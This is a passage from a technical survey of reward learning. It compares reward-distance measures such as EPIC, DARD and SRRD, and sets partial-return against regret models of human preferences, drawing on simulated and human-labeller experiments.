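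The reason is that each such action has at least two possible next states across the two environments, and its rewards have to satisfy only two equations, one that keeps the old average fixed and one that sets the new average to L(s, a). The two lists of probabilities differ and each adds up to 1, so neither is a multiple of the other, and the equations always have a solution.

Suppose again that the chance of the jump from B landing in G rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the reward is x for landing in G and y for landing in A, the equations are

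0.5x + 0.5y = −1
0.6x + 0.4y = L

For L = 1, the solution is x = 9 and y = −11. A learner that infers these rewards fits a Boltzmann-rational expert's behaviour in the old environment perfectly. In the new environment, jumping earns 1 on average under the inferred rewards, so the learner's agent jumps from B whenever it can. Under the true rewards, that policy is worth −2.33 from B, compared with −1 for walking to the exit. If the chance of landing in G rose only to 0.501, rewards of 999 and −1,001 would have the same effect.

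Skalse and Abate give an example in which the agent does the opposite of what it should. In a slippery grid, an agent that tries to move right lands directly right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. Giving a reward of 1 for every outcome produces the same average reward as giving −1 for the first outcome and 2 for each of the other two. If the floor is no longer slippery, moving right earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

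The theorem covers any data source that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged, including optimal policies, Boltzmann-rational policies and anything else computed from a Q-function. In principle, it does not cover segment comparisons, because a segment includes the state where the agent landed. In the jump example, a person would prefer landing in G to landing in A half the time under the true rewards, but practically every time under rewards of 9 and −11.

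This benefit has two limits. Comparisons give no information about transitions that are impossible in the old environment, so they don't help if the new one has a shortcut from A to G. They also reveal the split only if people judge outcomes. Under the regret model, people judge decisions by their optimal advantage, which S′-redistribution does not change, so even unlimited comparisons would not determine the split.

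### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Researchers often test reward-learning methods on tasks where they know the true reward, usually by training a policy on the learned reward and measuring how much true reward it earns. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good reward function can do badly on this test if the training algorithm fails to optimise it, and a bad one can do well if its mistakes don't show in the test environment. For example, if a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third, the agent still goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst option.

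Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing the reward functions directly with a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward function into a standard form that contains no shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from the same distribution, and A is a random action. To see why this works, let m be the average potential. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term, and it adds these amounts to the other three:

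- γ[γm − Φ(s′)]
- −[γm − Φ(s)]
- −γ[γm − m]

All of these add up to zero, so a reward function and any shaped version of it have the same standard form.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, and converts it into a distance, √[(1 − ρ)/2]. The distance is 0 for perfect positive correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the distance either.

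Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions for a small grid that have the same optimal policy when moves are reliable. The EPIC distance between them was 0.27. When the agent can slip, one of them makes it optimal to take a more heavily penalized route away from a cliff. In another test, the researchers used simulated data to learn reward functions for a maze. A reward function learned from trajectory comparisons was about 0.07 from the true one, and policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. Two reward functions from an inverse reinforcement learning method were about 0.57 and 0.78 from the true one, and policies trained on them did far worse. The same pattern held after the researchers moved the maze's wall. The policies that the inverse reinforcement learning method trained alongside its reward functions had performed well in the original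 maze, so these results don't show that the demonstrations contained too little information.

The result also depends on which transitions are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function that was correct everywhere except near one rarely visited state, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from a random policy, but 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

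EPIC removes shaping but not S′-redistribution. *STARC* (2023) proves that, as a result, no measure of its kind can reliably bound how much worse a policy can be, relative to the range of possible returns. For example, suppose the jump from B earns 1,001 for landing in G and −999 for landing in A under one reward function, and 999 and −1,001 under another. The large shared component makes the two reward functions almost perfectly correlated. But if both landings are equally likely, the jump earns 1 on average under the first and −1 under the second, which can lead to opposite decisions. Gleave and colleagues proved a bound on the loss from using the wrong reward function, but it grows with the size of the rewards, so it is too loose to be much use here.

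*STARC* proposes measures that also remove differences due to S′-redistribution, which requires fixing the transition probabilities. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether those probabilities will change. If the jump landed in G 60 per cent of the time, it would earn 201 under the first reward function and 199 under the second, and EPIC's rating of them as similar would be correct.

EPIC has a practical problem too. Its standard form uses rewards for transitions between any two states, including impossible ones. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function has never seen such a transition, so the reward it assigns is likely to be arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to draw the next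 states:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ one it could reach from s′. The potentials cancel as before, and most of the transitions are possible or nearly so. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of policies trained on learned rewards better than EPIC did. But DARD gives less protection against changes in the environment, so Wulfe and colleagues recommend it where the transition probabilities are unlikely to change much.

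Both measures assume that the sample contains most of the transitions they need. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that this is often false. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested EPIC's standard form on a task with eight states, using 1,000 random potentials. The standard form of a transition should be the same for every potential, and with a complete sample it was. With a third of the transitions missing, its standard deviation across the potentials was 2.84, and with 77 per cent missing it was 7.36, although the unshaped reward was 1.

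Nyanhongo and colleagues' measure, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds four averages to the standard form. They chose these averages so that the potentials cancel using mostly transitions that the sample is likely to contain. They proved that the remaining shaping error, relative to the largest possible standard-form reward, is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. The proof assumes that few transitions are missing from the averages that follow the environment's dynamics.

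They then compared samples from pairs of reward functions that differed only by shaping, so the correct distance was zero. SRRD approached zero with fewer transitions than the other two. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the samples covered less than 10 per cent of all combinations, and EPIC did almost as badly as a plain correlation that did not remove shaping. In another experiment, they used each measure to identify which agent a reward function came from. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and more accurate than DARD in 24.

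### Comparing a reward function with a person's rankings

All these measures need a second reward function for comparison, but outside benchmarks nobody has the true one. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues uses a person's rankings instead. For each pair of trajectories, or of probability distributions over trajectories, that the person has ranked, it checks whether the reward function ranks them the same way by expected return:

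σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number that they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings that runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

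For example, suppose a reward function gives a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a safe drive and a 10 per cent chance of a crash then has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the two rankings match on the other five, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without the gamble, σ would be 1.

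Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid where an agent must find food and water and spend as little time hungry as possible. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from a domain expert but actually generated from the task's own performance measure. In each of four rounds, they chose between two reward functions. Each participant did this under three conditions:

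| Information shown | Chose the reward function that trained better policies | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Coefficient added | 93% | 1.96 |
| Coefficient and a plot of the rankings added | 95% | 1.83 |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant. Participants also took about half as long on average with the coefficient alone, but that difference was not significant. The times also exclude the work of producing the ranking. The study shows that the coefficient helps when the expert's ranking is correct and consistent, but real experts' rankings may not be.

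In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants tuned reward functions for a landing task instead of choosing between finished ones. Agents trained on the tuned reward functions landed successfully 63 per cent of the time if the participants had seen the coefficient, and 20 per cent if they had not.

The number of rankings the coefficient needs seems to depend on the task. In the food-and-water grid, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. For a racing game, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient needed a large enough dataset to reliably predict which trained agents would be preferred. The full dataset had 400 preferences, but the paper's main experiments collected at most 40 per run, which is probably too few for the coefficient to help much.

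### Whether a test should ignore shaping

EPIC, DARD and SRRD are designed to ignore potential shaping. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient also ignores it, provided that the options in each pair share a start-state distribution. Muslimani and colleagues argue that a test affected by shaping would give different scores to reward functions that are equivalent in use. Gleave and colleagues showed that this effect can be large. On a simple task with random starting points, the distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0.56 under a measure based on the correlation of episode returns, but less than 0.001 under EPIC. Ignoring the potential is also fairer, because demonstrations cannot determine it, and a test that counted it would partly score an arbitrary choice by the learning algorithm.

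Whether shaping should count as error depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish between imitating an expert, where the inferred preferences need not match the expert's real ones, and understanding what someone wants, where they should match as closely as possible. A wrong potential makes individual steps look better or worse than they are, even when the best policy stays the same. It can also lead to a wrong policy if the discount factor changes, and it affects how quickly an agent learns. Muslimani and colleagues themselves argue that an agent's performance throughout its lifetime matters, not only its final policy, which is a reason to care about the potential.

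An engineer who will train an agent to convergence with the original discount factor is better off with a distance that ignores shaping. But a distance of zero can mislead someone who wants to reuse the reward with other discount factors or read it as a description of a person's values. In the three-state task, EPIC assigns a distance of zero between the original reward and the one shaped with Φ(B) = 3, although the two predict very different preferences between A→B and B→G.

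Checking a learned reward against new segment comparisons would therefore count the shaping as an error, but checking it against comparisons of complete episodes from the same start would not. An engineer who has a reference reward can also compute the correlation before and after removing shaping, as Nyanhongo and colleagues did. If the distance is large before and close to zero after, shaping accounts for almost all of the difference between the two reward functions.

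## Simulated labellers whose preferences follow regret

Under the partial-return model, we can infer the potential from comparisons but not from behaviour. This difference disappears under the regret model, which Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022, because labellers in that model judge the decisions in a segment instead of adding up its rewards.

One of their examples compares two clips of a fast-moving car. In the first, the car heads for a brick wall, but the clip ends just before the crash, so its total reward is zero. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape and receives a small penalty. The partial-return model predicts a preference for the first clip, while the regret model predicts a preference for the second because the driver did as well as possible from a bad starting position.

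### The regret model

The regret of a segment is the expected return that its decisions gave away. If every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a segment with n transitions is

regret(σ) = V⋆(s₀) − [G(σ) + γⁿV⋆(sₙ)]

The first term is the best return available at the start. The bracket contains the reward the agent collected and the best return still available at the end.

When outcomes depend on chance, this formula would count bad luck as regret. Knox and colleagues therefore replace the outcome of each action with its expected value. Each step then contributes V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a), which is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed:

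regret(σ) = −[A⋆(s₀, a₀) + γA⋆(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹A⋆(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)]

The choice probability has the same logistic form as before, with lower regret now making a segment more attractive:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)]))

If outcomes are certain and both segments run from the same start state to a terminal state, this probability equals the one the partial-return model gives, because the value of the start state cancels and terminal states have zero value.

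The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is harder in unfamiliar tasks. It also assumes that they prefer a good decision with an unlucky result to a bad decision with a lucky one, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or its result, depending on their training and on how the question is asked.

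Potential shaping leaves every optimal advantage, and therefore every regret, unchanged. In the regret formula for deterministic outcomes, V⋆(s₀) falls by Φ(s₀), G(σ) changes by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and γⁿV⋆(sₙ) falls by γⁿΦ(sₙ). These changes cancel. In the three-state task, the steps A→B and B→G have zero regret, and B→A and A→A have a regret of 2. With β = 1, a labeller therefore prefers A→B to B→A 88 per cent of the time and is indifferent between A→B and B→G, whatever the value of Φ(B).

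### What regret comparisons determine

If the choice probabilities are exact and β is known, comparisons of single steps determine the difference between any two optimal advantages. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, so assigning zero to the most preferred steps gives the advantages of all the others. For example, suppose a labeller with β = 1 prefers A→A to A→B 12 per cent of the time. The log-odds are −2 and A→B has an advantage of zero, so the advantage of staying in A is −2.

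Longer segments give the same result if they may continue past the end of an episode, where every step has an advantage of zero. Suppose two reward functions, with optimal advantages A₁ and A₂, produce the same choice probabilities for all n-step segments:

- The total advantage of a segment can differ between the two functions only by a constant that is the same for all segments. Both totals have a maximum of zero, which the agent reaches by taking only best actions, so this constant is zero.
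- A segment of best actions under the first function has a total of zero under both. No advantage is positive, so each of these actions must also be a best action under the second function.
- Now let the agent take any action a in state s and continue with best actions under the first function. The segment's total is A₁(s, a) under the first function and A₂(s, a) under the second, so these two advantages are equal.

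The same argument works with discounting if the learner knows the discount factor. Two reward functions with the same optimal advantages differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, by the earlier proof for Boltzmann-rational policies. Regret comparisons therefore identify reward up to these two changes, just as a Boltzmann-rational policy does. Both kinds of data determine the optimal advantages, so either can be calculated from the other.

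Unlike partial-return comparisons of equally long segments, regret comparisons can reveal a constant added to every reward. Adding 0.5 to the reward for each move in the three-state task doesn't change the best policy, but it lowers the regret of going from B back to A from 2 to 1, because each wasted move now loses less reward. The probability of preferring A→B to B→A therefore falls from 88 to 73 per cent. In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant changes neither the preferences nor the best policy.

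Regret comparisons are therefore no more useful than demonstrations for learning a reward that will be reused with a different discount factor or different transition probabilities.

Much weaker assumptions are enough if the goal is only to find an optimal policy. Knox and colleagues proved that regret preferences recover the set of optimal policies if labellers choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly when regrets are equal. The noise can otherwise take any form, or be absent. In their proof, the learner has unlimited comparisons of all segments of some fixed length and does not need to know the discount factor.

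The proof uses the segments with zero regret, which rank above all others and contain only optimal actions. Every optimal action appears in at least one of these segments, since the agent can take it and then continue optimally. The actions in these segments are therefore exactly the optimal actions in each state. Any reward function and discount factor that reproduce the preferences must give the same optimal actions.

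The learner still can't always find the discount factor. With one-step segments, different combinations of reward and discount factor can produce the same optimal advantages, but they all lead to the same optimal policies.

### Each model learning from its own labels

These theorems assume unlimited data. To see how the models compare with limited data, Knox and colleagues randomly generated 100 deterministic grid tasks. The grids were 5 to 10 squares high and 3 to 15 wide. Each had one destination and a penalty of 1 per move, and many also had squares that gave small bonuses, gave larger penalties or ended the episode in failure. Each segment was three random moves from a random square.

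The researchers labelled the same pairs of segments with each of the two models, using the model's formula and the true reward. They then used each model to fit a reward function to the labels it had produced, and computed the best policy for that function with a planning algorithm. They scored policies on a scale where a uniformly random policy gets 0 and an optimal one gets 1, and counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal.

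Fitting the regret model takes more computation, because every change to the candidate reward changes V⋆ and Q⋆. To avoid solving the task again each time, the researchers calculated in advance how much of each kind of reward each policy in a large collection would receive. They then estimated V⋆ and Q⋆ for any candidate from the policies that did best under it. They left out policies that were optimal under the true reward, which made the problem harder for the regret model.

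The table gives the number of tasks, out of 100, in which each model led to a near-optimal policy.

| Comparisons in the training data | Regret model | Partial-return model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

The regret model did better at every dataset size, with and without label noise. The difference in the policies' average scores was statistically significant in 12 of the 14 combinations of size and noise. The two exceptions were the datasets with only three comparisons. The same β produces different error rates under the two models, which could have explained the gap if it had appeared only with noisy labels.

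Some training segments continued after the end of an episode. When the researchers removed them, the partial-return model did worse, as one might expect from its undetermined constant, and the regret model did about as well as before.

In 30 of the tasks, the researchers also varied segment length from 1 to 20 steps. Without noise, longer segments clearly improved the partial-return model's results but had no significant effect on the regret model's. At 20 steps, the two models did about equally well. A segment that long can contain a whole route to the destination, so its partial return includes consequences that a shorter segment would leave out.

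A separate experiment, in 5 × 5 grids, added randomness. The agent could finish at a safe exit with a reward of 50 or at a risky exit that gave one of two rewards with equal probability. Each model learned from 3,000 of its own comparisons, in ten grids for each pair of rewards.

| Risky exit pays | Regret model, with or without noise | Partial-return model, no noise | Partial-return model, with noise |
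|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −50 | 10 of 10 near-optimal | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 or −50 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 or −1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 or −1,000 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The risky exit is worth 475 on average in the second row and −450 in the fourth. As with the earlier gamble, a noiseless ranking of the outcomes is the same in both cases.

The researchers also trained each model on the other's labels, and both did worse than on their own. The partial-return model did better on regret labels than the regret model did on partial-return labels, so wrongly assuming regret harms performance more than wrongly assuming partial return.

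### Fitting the partial-return model to regret preferences

Most reward-learning algorithms assume that people's preferences follow partial return. Knox and colleagues showed in their later paper on optimal advantage what these algorithms learn if preferences follow regret instead. The two models differ only in what they sum over the steps of a segment, which is reward in the partial-return model and optimal advantage in the regret model. An algorithm that assumes partial return but learns from regret preferences will therefore learn the optimal advantage and treat it as reward.

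This function is the true reward shaped with Φ = V⋆ (up to an S′-redistribution if outcomes depend on chance), so it has the same optimal policies as the true reward.

Knox and colleagues also give a direct proof, which applies to any reward function whose highest reward in each state is exactly zero. No policy can have a positive return under such a function, because no reward is positive. A policy that always picks an action with zero reward has a return of zero, so V⋆(s) = 0 in every state. The Bellman equation then reduces to

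Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × 0 = R(s, a)

The best actions are those with zero reward. If the reward is the optimal advantage of the original task, these are also the optimal actions in that task.

The discount factor no longer appears in the equation. An agent that uses the optimal advantage as its reward can therefore look only one step ahead and still behave optimally, because the reward already accounts for what follows. It can act greedily, choosing the action with the highest learned value in each state, without reinforcement learning.

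In practice, the learned function contains errors, and one of them, the undetermined constant, can remain even with unlimited data. Suppose the learner adds 1.5 to every advantage in the three-state task. A→B and B→G now earn 1.5, and B→A earns −0.5. A round trip between A and B earns 1, so an agent that maximises total reward never leaves. An agent that acts greedily still goes from B to G, because 1.5 is greater than −0.5.

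### Simulations with the learned advantage

Knox and colleagues measured this effect by generating noiseless regret labels in 30 random grid tasks and fitting a function with the partial-return model. They compared datasets of three-step segments with and without steps after the end of an episode. Including these steps substantially improved the agents that used the learned function as a reward. Acting greedily on the function worked about equally well with or without them. Noisy labels gave similar results.

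The extra steps helped because they brought the highest learned value in each state closer to the zero that the proof requires, though not all the way. The researchers could also force it to zero by subtracting it from all the values in that state. When they did this in 90 small grids, using the function as reward performed the same as acting greedily on it. They advise against this correction in practice because it could change the best policy if people's preferences actually follow partial return.

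The same 90 grids suggested a way to predict when the two uses of the learned function would give different results. In 60 of them, the best policy eventually ends the episode, and in the other 30 it goes on forever. Without discounting, an agent can collect unlimited reward if some loop has a positive total under the learned function, so it will never finish. If every loop has a negative total, it will finish as soon as that pays. Using the function as reward should therefore do worse than acting greedily if this tendency is wrong for the task, and at least as well if it is right. (The paper's table of predictions has the two methods the other way round, which contradicts this explanation.)

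The researchers did 1,080 runs, one for each combination of the 90 grids, three dataset sizes, two segment lengths, and labels with or without noise. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of these differences matched the prediction based on the best-scoring loop. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal. This strongly supports the explanation, although the idea came from studying the same grids the researchers used to test it.

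This result is less useful to a designer than it appears from the numbers. Nobody has worked out what determines whether the best loop has a positive or negative total under a learned function, so whether an agent is too eager or too reluctant to end an episode can depend on chance. Knox and colleagues warn that this arbitrary bias often remains even when the data include steps after the end of an episode.

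Agents do learn faster with the learned function as reward than with the true reward. In 100 grid tasks, the researchers fitted the function to 100,000 noiseless regret comparisons and then trained agents by Q-learning. The agents learned fastest from the exact optimal advantage, more slowly from the learned version and slowest from the true reward. All these differences were highly significant.

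Wiewiora's result on Q-learning explains why. Shaping with V⋆ gives the agent the same head start as initialising every Q-table entry for state s to V⋆(s), so it has to learn only how much worse the bad actions are. However, the comparison somewhat favoured the learned function, because the researchers had tuned the Q-learning settings on ten such functions. Acting greedily on the learned function did better than every agent that needed a reinforcement learning step, because it involved no trial and error.

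### What artificial labels can test

With simulated labellers, researchers know the true reward, and they can repeat an experiment many times and change one assumption at a time. The tests in which each model learned from its own labels measure how informative people's answers would be if people followed that model exactly. The tests with mismatched models measure how much damage a wrong assumption does. Establishing which model describes people better requires comparisons by human labellers, because in both kinds of test the researchers chose the rule that produced the labels.

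A simulated regret labeller also uses information that a person couldn't have in most tasks. In these small grids, a computer can calculate V⋆ and Q⋆ almost exactly. A person judging a complicated robot would have to guess what the best policy could achieve from each state, and those guesses could be systematically wrong.

The choice of artificial labels can affect studies that are not about preference models. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method for correcting a badly specified reward function. Labelling short segments by partial return would have confused whether the method can repair the reward with whether it can learn from an unrealistic model of people. The study therefore compares full trajectories by their summed reward, although a single judgement on a long trajectory gives little information about which steps were good.

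### Learning a policy without a reward function

If regret comparisons contain the same information as behaviour, a learner might as well look for the behaviour directly. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) does this with a policy that maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness. For such a policy, the advantage of an action, measured with the bonus included, is proportional to the logarithm of its probability:

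A⋆(s, a) = α ln π⋆(a | s)

Here α is the weight of the bonus. Substituting this into the regret model gives a preference probability that depends only on how likely the policy is to take the actions in each segment. The algorithm uses ordinary supervised learning to adjust the policy until these probabilities match the labels. With unlimited data, it converges to the optimal policy.

The fitting uses no reward function, so there is no potential function to get wrong. There is also no undetermined constant, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so the algorithm can't raise all the log-probabilities by the same amount. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) starts from the same approach to learn policies that must also be safe.

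*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) criticises the approach for treating all segments as if an optimal policy had produced them. If two segments turn out differently because one came from a worse policy, a learner that ignores this may attribute the difference to chance in the environment. The paper proposes recording which policy produced each segment and defining regret as how far that policy falls short of the optimal one. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also accounts for the policy that produced the data, and applies the idea to language models.

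### Adding the value of the last state

Another group of models keeps the partial return but adds what the labeller expects to happen next. In the simplest version, which Knox and colleagues called the expected return model, the score of a segment with certain outcomes is

G(σ) + γⁿV⋆(sₙ)

This score is the bracketed expression from the regret formula, without the value of the start state. Potential shaping changes G(σ) by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) and lowers the second term by γⁿΦ(sₙ), so the score changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the first state.

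If two segments start in the same state, the remaining effect of shaping cancels, so shaping can't change the preference between them. In that case, the expected return and regret models agree completely when outcomes are certain, because the start-state value cancels from the difference in regret, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* points out. If the segments start in different states, preferences under the expected return model still depend on the potential.

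The table shows how shaping the three-state task with Φ(B) = 3 changes the choice probabilities under each model, with β = 1.

| Preference | Partial return | Expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B over A→A | 73% → 98% | 88% → 88% | 88% → 88% |
| A→B over B→A | 50% → 99.8% | 73% → 98% | 88% → 88% |
| A→B over B→G | 50% → 99.8% | 27% → 88% | 50% → 50% |

Under the expected return model, a good starting position raises the score. Before shaping, the model ranks B→G above A→B only because the agent in B starts closer to the exit.

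*SP3O*, from August 2026, uses a related model in which the labeller predicts the future behaviour of the policy that produced the segment, instead of the optimal policy. The score of a segment of L state-action pairs is the discounted reward of the first L − 1 pairs plus γᴸ⁻¹Q(s_L, a_L), where Q is that policy's Q-function. The paper argues that this is easier for people than what the regret model requires, because they can extrapolate from what they have just seen without knowing the best policy. Shaping also lowers this policy's Q-values by the potential, so the score again falls by the potential of the first state.

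The algorithm collects several answers about each pair of segments, converts the share of votes into log-odds and treats the result as an estimate of the difference in score. It uses these estimates to improve the policy without fitting a reward function.

A bound in the paper describes how to choose the segment length. Suppose the labeller sees N steps in total and misjudges the last Q-value by at most ν. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating a policy's value from segments is at most

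[1/(1 − γ)] √[L ln(2/δ)/N] + γᴸ⁻¹ν

The first term grows with L because longer segments mean fewer independent examples, and the second shrinks because discounting reduces the weight of the labeller's forecast. With γ = 0.99, 96 per cent of the forecasting error remains for a segment of 5 steps and 61 per cent for one of 50. In simulations with a running robot, the best segment length increased with the number of steps the labeller could see, which is consistent with the bound.

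The main tests used three simulated robots and compared SP3O with three algorithms that learn from whole trajectories. SP3O used segments of 5, 20 or 50 steps. In the longest episodes, SP3O with at least one of these segment lengths beat all the competing algorithms on every robot. The simulated labeller had two advantages over a person. It gave 50 answers about each pair, and it calculated the Q-value from the rewards that the agent collected after the segment ended, which a person would have had to guess from the clip.

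SP3O also did well in a language-model test where the labels did not depend on what came after each sentence. A toxicity classifier compared individual sentences, and SP3O used the comparisons to train a six-billion-parameter model to write less toxic text. For a given amount of change to the model, SP3O reduced toxicity more than one competing algorithm and about as much as another. Comparing short pieces can therefore work well even if the labeller ignores what follows, at least when each piece can be judged on its own.

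Wrong forecasts raise a further problem. Marklund and Van Roy describe a grid in which the person has false beliefs about the task, which can lead a learner that assumes regret preferences to mistakenly infer a large reward at the left end. Under their own model, a learner that fits the reward and the person's expectations as separate functions can recover the reward even if the expectations are wrong.

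## Experiments with human labellers

To test which model people follow, a researcher needs to know the reward they have in mind. Knox and colleagues therefore taught people a reward function in the form of a game. They could then calculate the partial return and regret of any segment and check which better predicted people's choices.

### The delivery game

The player drives a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid, one square at a time. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and both end the episode. Any other move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. Some squares have a coin, which adds 1, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. Coins never disappear, but a coin at best raises the reward for a move to 0, so the van can't gain reward by driving in circles.

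Knox and colleagues wanted bad driving to be easy to spot but the best route to be hard to work out from most squares. This made the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people recognise optimal decisions.

The subjects were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The instructions gave all rewards in dollars and set the goal of maximising the van's financial outcome. The workers drove the van on practice maps, each of which taught one or two rules, and then played two episodes on the map used in the study. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, mostly three moves long. They could prefer either segment, call the two the same or answer "can't tell". The researchers left the "can't tell" answers out of the data.

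The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for scoring too low on a test of the rules, and another 35 for at least once preferring a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 provided 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs of segments.

These pairs were not a random sample. The first round, which provided 1,437 of the preferences, included many pairs on which the two models disagree. The researchers added a second round only to help the partial-return model, which had performed very badly on the first round's data.

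### The effect of start and end values

Moves in the game are deterministic, so the only difference between the two models is that the regret model also counts the change in state value from the start of a segment to its end, V⋆(sₙ) − V⋆(s₀). This change is positive if the van ends up in a better position than it started in.

To isolate this effect, Knox and colleagues looked at pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return. The partial-return model gives all such pairs the same choice probability, so the change in state value should not affect choices. Two groups of pairs, those with differences of −1 and −2, were large and varied enough for the test. In both, people tended to prefer the segment with the better change in state value (rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001).

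The researchers then measured how well each model predicted preferences it had not been fitted to. They also tested a more flexible model, which scores a segment as

w₀V⋆(s₀) + w₁G(σ) + w₂V⋆(sₙ)

and fits the three weights to the data. The table gives the weights relative to the weight on partial return, and the average cross-entropy loss per preference.

| Model | Start value | Partial return | End value | Loss |
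|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds for every pair | – | – | – | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Fitted weights | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

The regret model predicted people's choices better than the partial-return model, but neither predicted them well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving people's actual answers a probability of about 57 per cent, against 54 per cent for the partial-return model's loss of 0.62. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because each answer of "same" contributes a loss of at least 0.69 under any of these models. Allowing for a constant chance of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, didn't improve the predictions.

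### How much of the potential people's choices reveal

The endpoint values matter for the mismatch between policies and preferences because they change under potential shaping. Without discounting, shaping adds Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) to the partial return and lowers the value of each state by its potential. The score in the flexible model therefore changes by

(w₁ − w₂)Φ(sₙ) − (w₁ + w₀)Φ(s₀)

With the partial-return weights, this is the full Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). With the regret weights, it is zero. With the fitted weights, it is

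0.06Φ(sₙ) − 0.47Φ(s₀)

If these weights also held under a shaped reward, people's choices would reveal almost nothing about the potential of the last state. They would reveal about half as much about the potential of the first state as they would under the partial-return model. In the three-state task with Φ(B) = 3, shaping would shift the preference between A→B and A→A, which start in the same state, only 6 per cent as much as under the partial-return model. For A→B and B→G, which start in different states, the shift would be about 27 per cent as large.

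So these people's answers would lack most of the extra information expected from the theorems. A learner could use the rest only if it knew the weights. A learner that assumed people judged segments by partial return would treat most of the end state's value as reward earned within the segment.

These percentages are rough. The weights are averages over ten fits to overlapping parts of one dataset, and they assume that people know V⋆. If people judge the value of a starting square less accurately than the value of a final square, the fitted weight on the start would be too small.

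### Policies learned from human preferences

Knox and colleagues next split the 1,812 preferences into training sets of equal size, used each model to fit a reward function to each set, and computed the best policy for each reward function. With 18 to 91 preferences per set, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. With 181 or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's policies still scored slightly higher on average. The difference in scores was statistically significant for sets of 36, 91, 181 and 362 preferences, but not for sets of 18 (p = 0.076).

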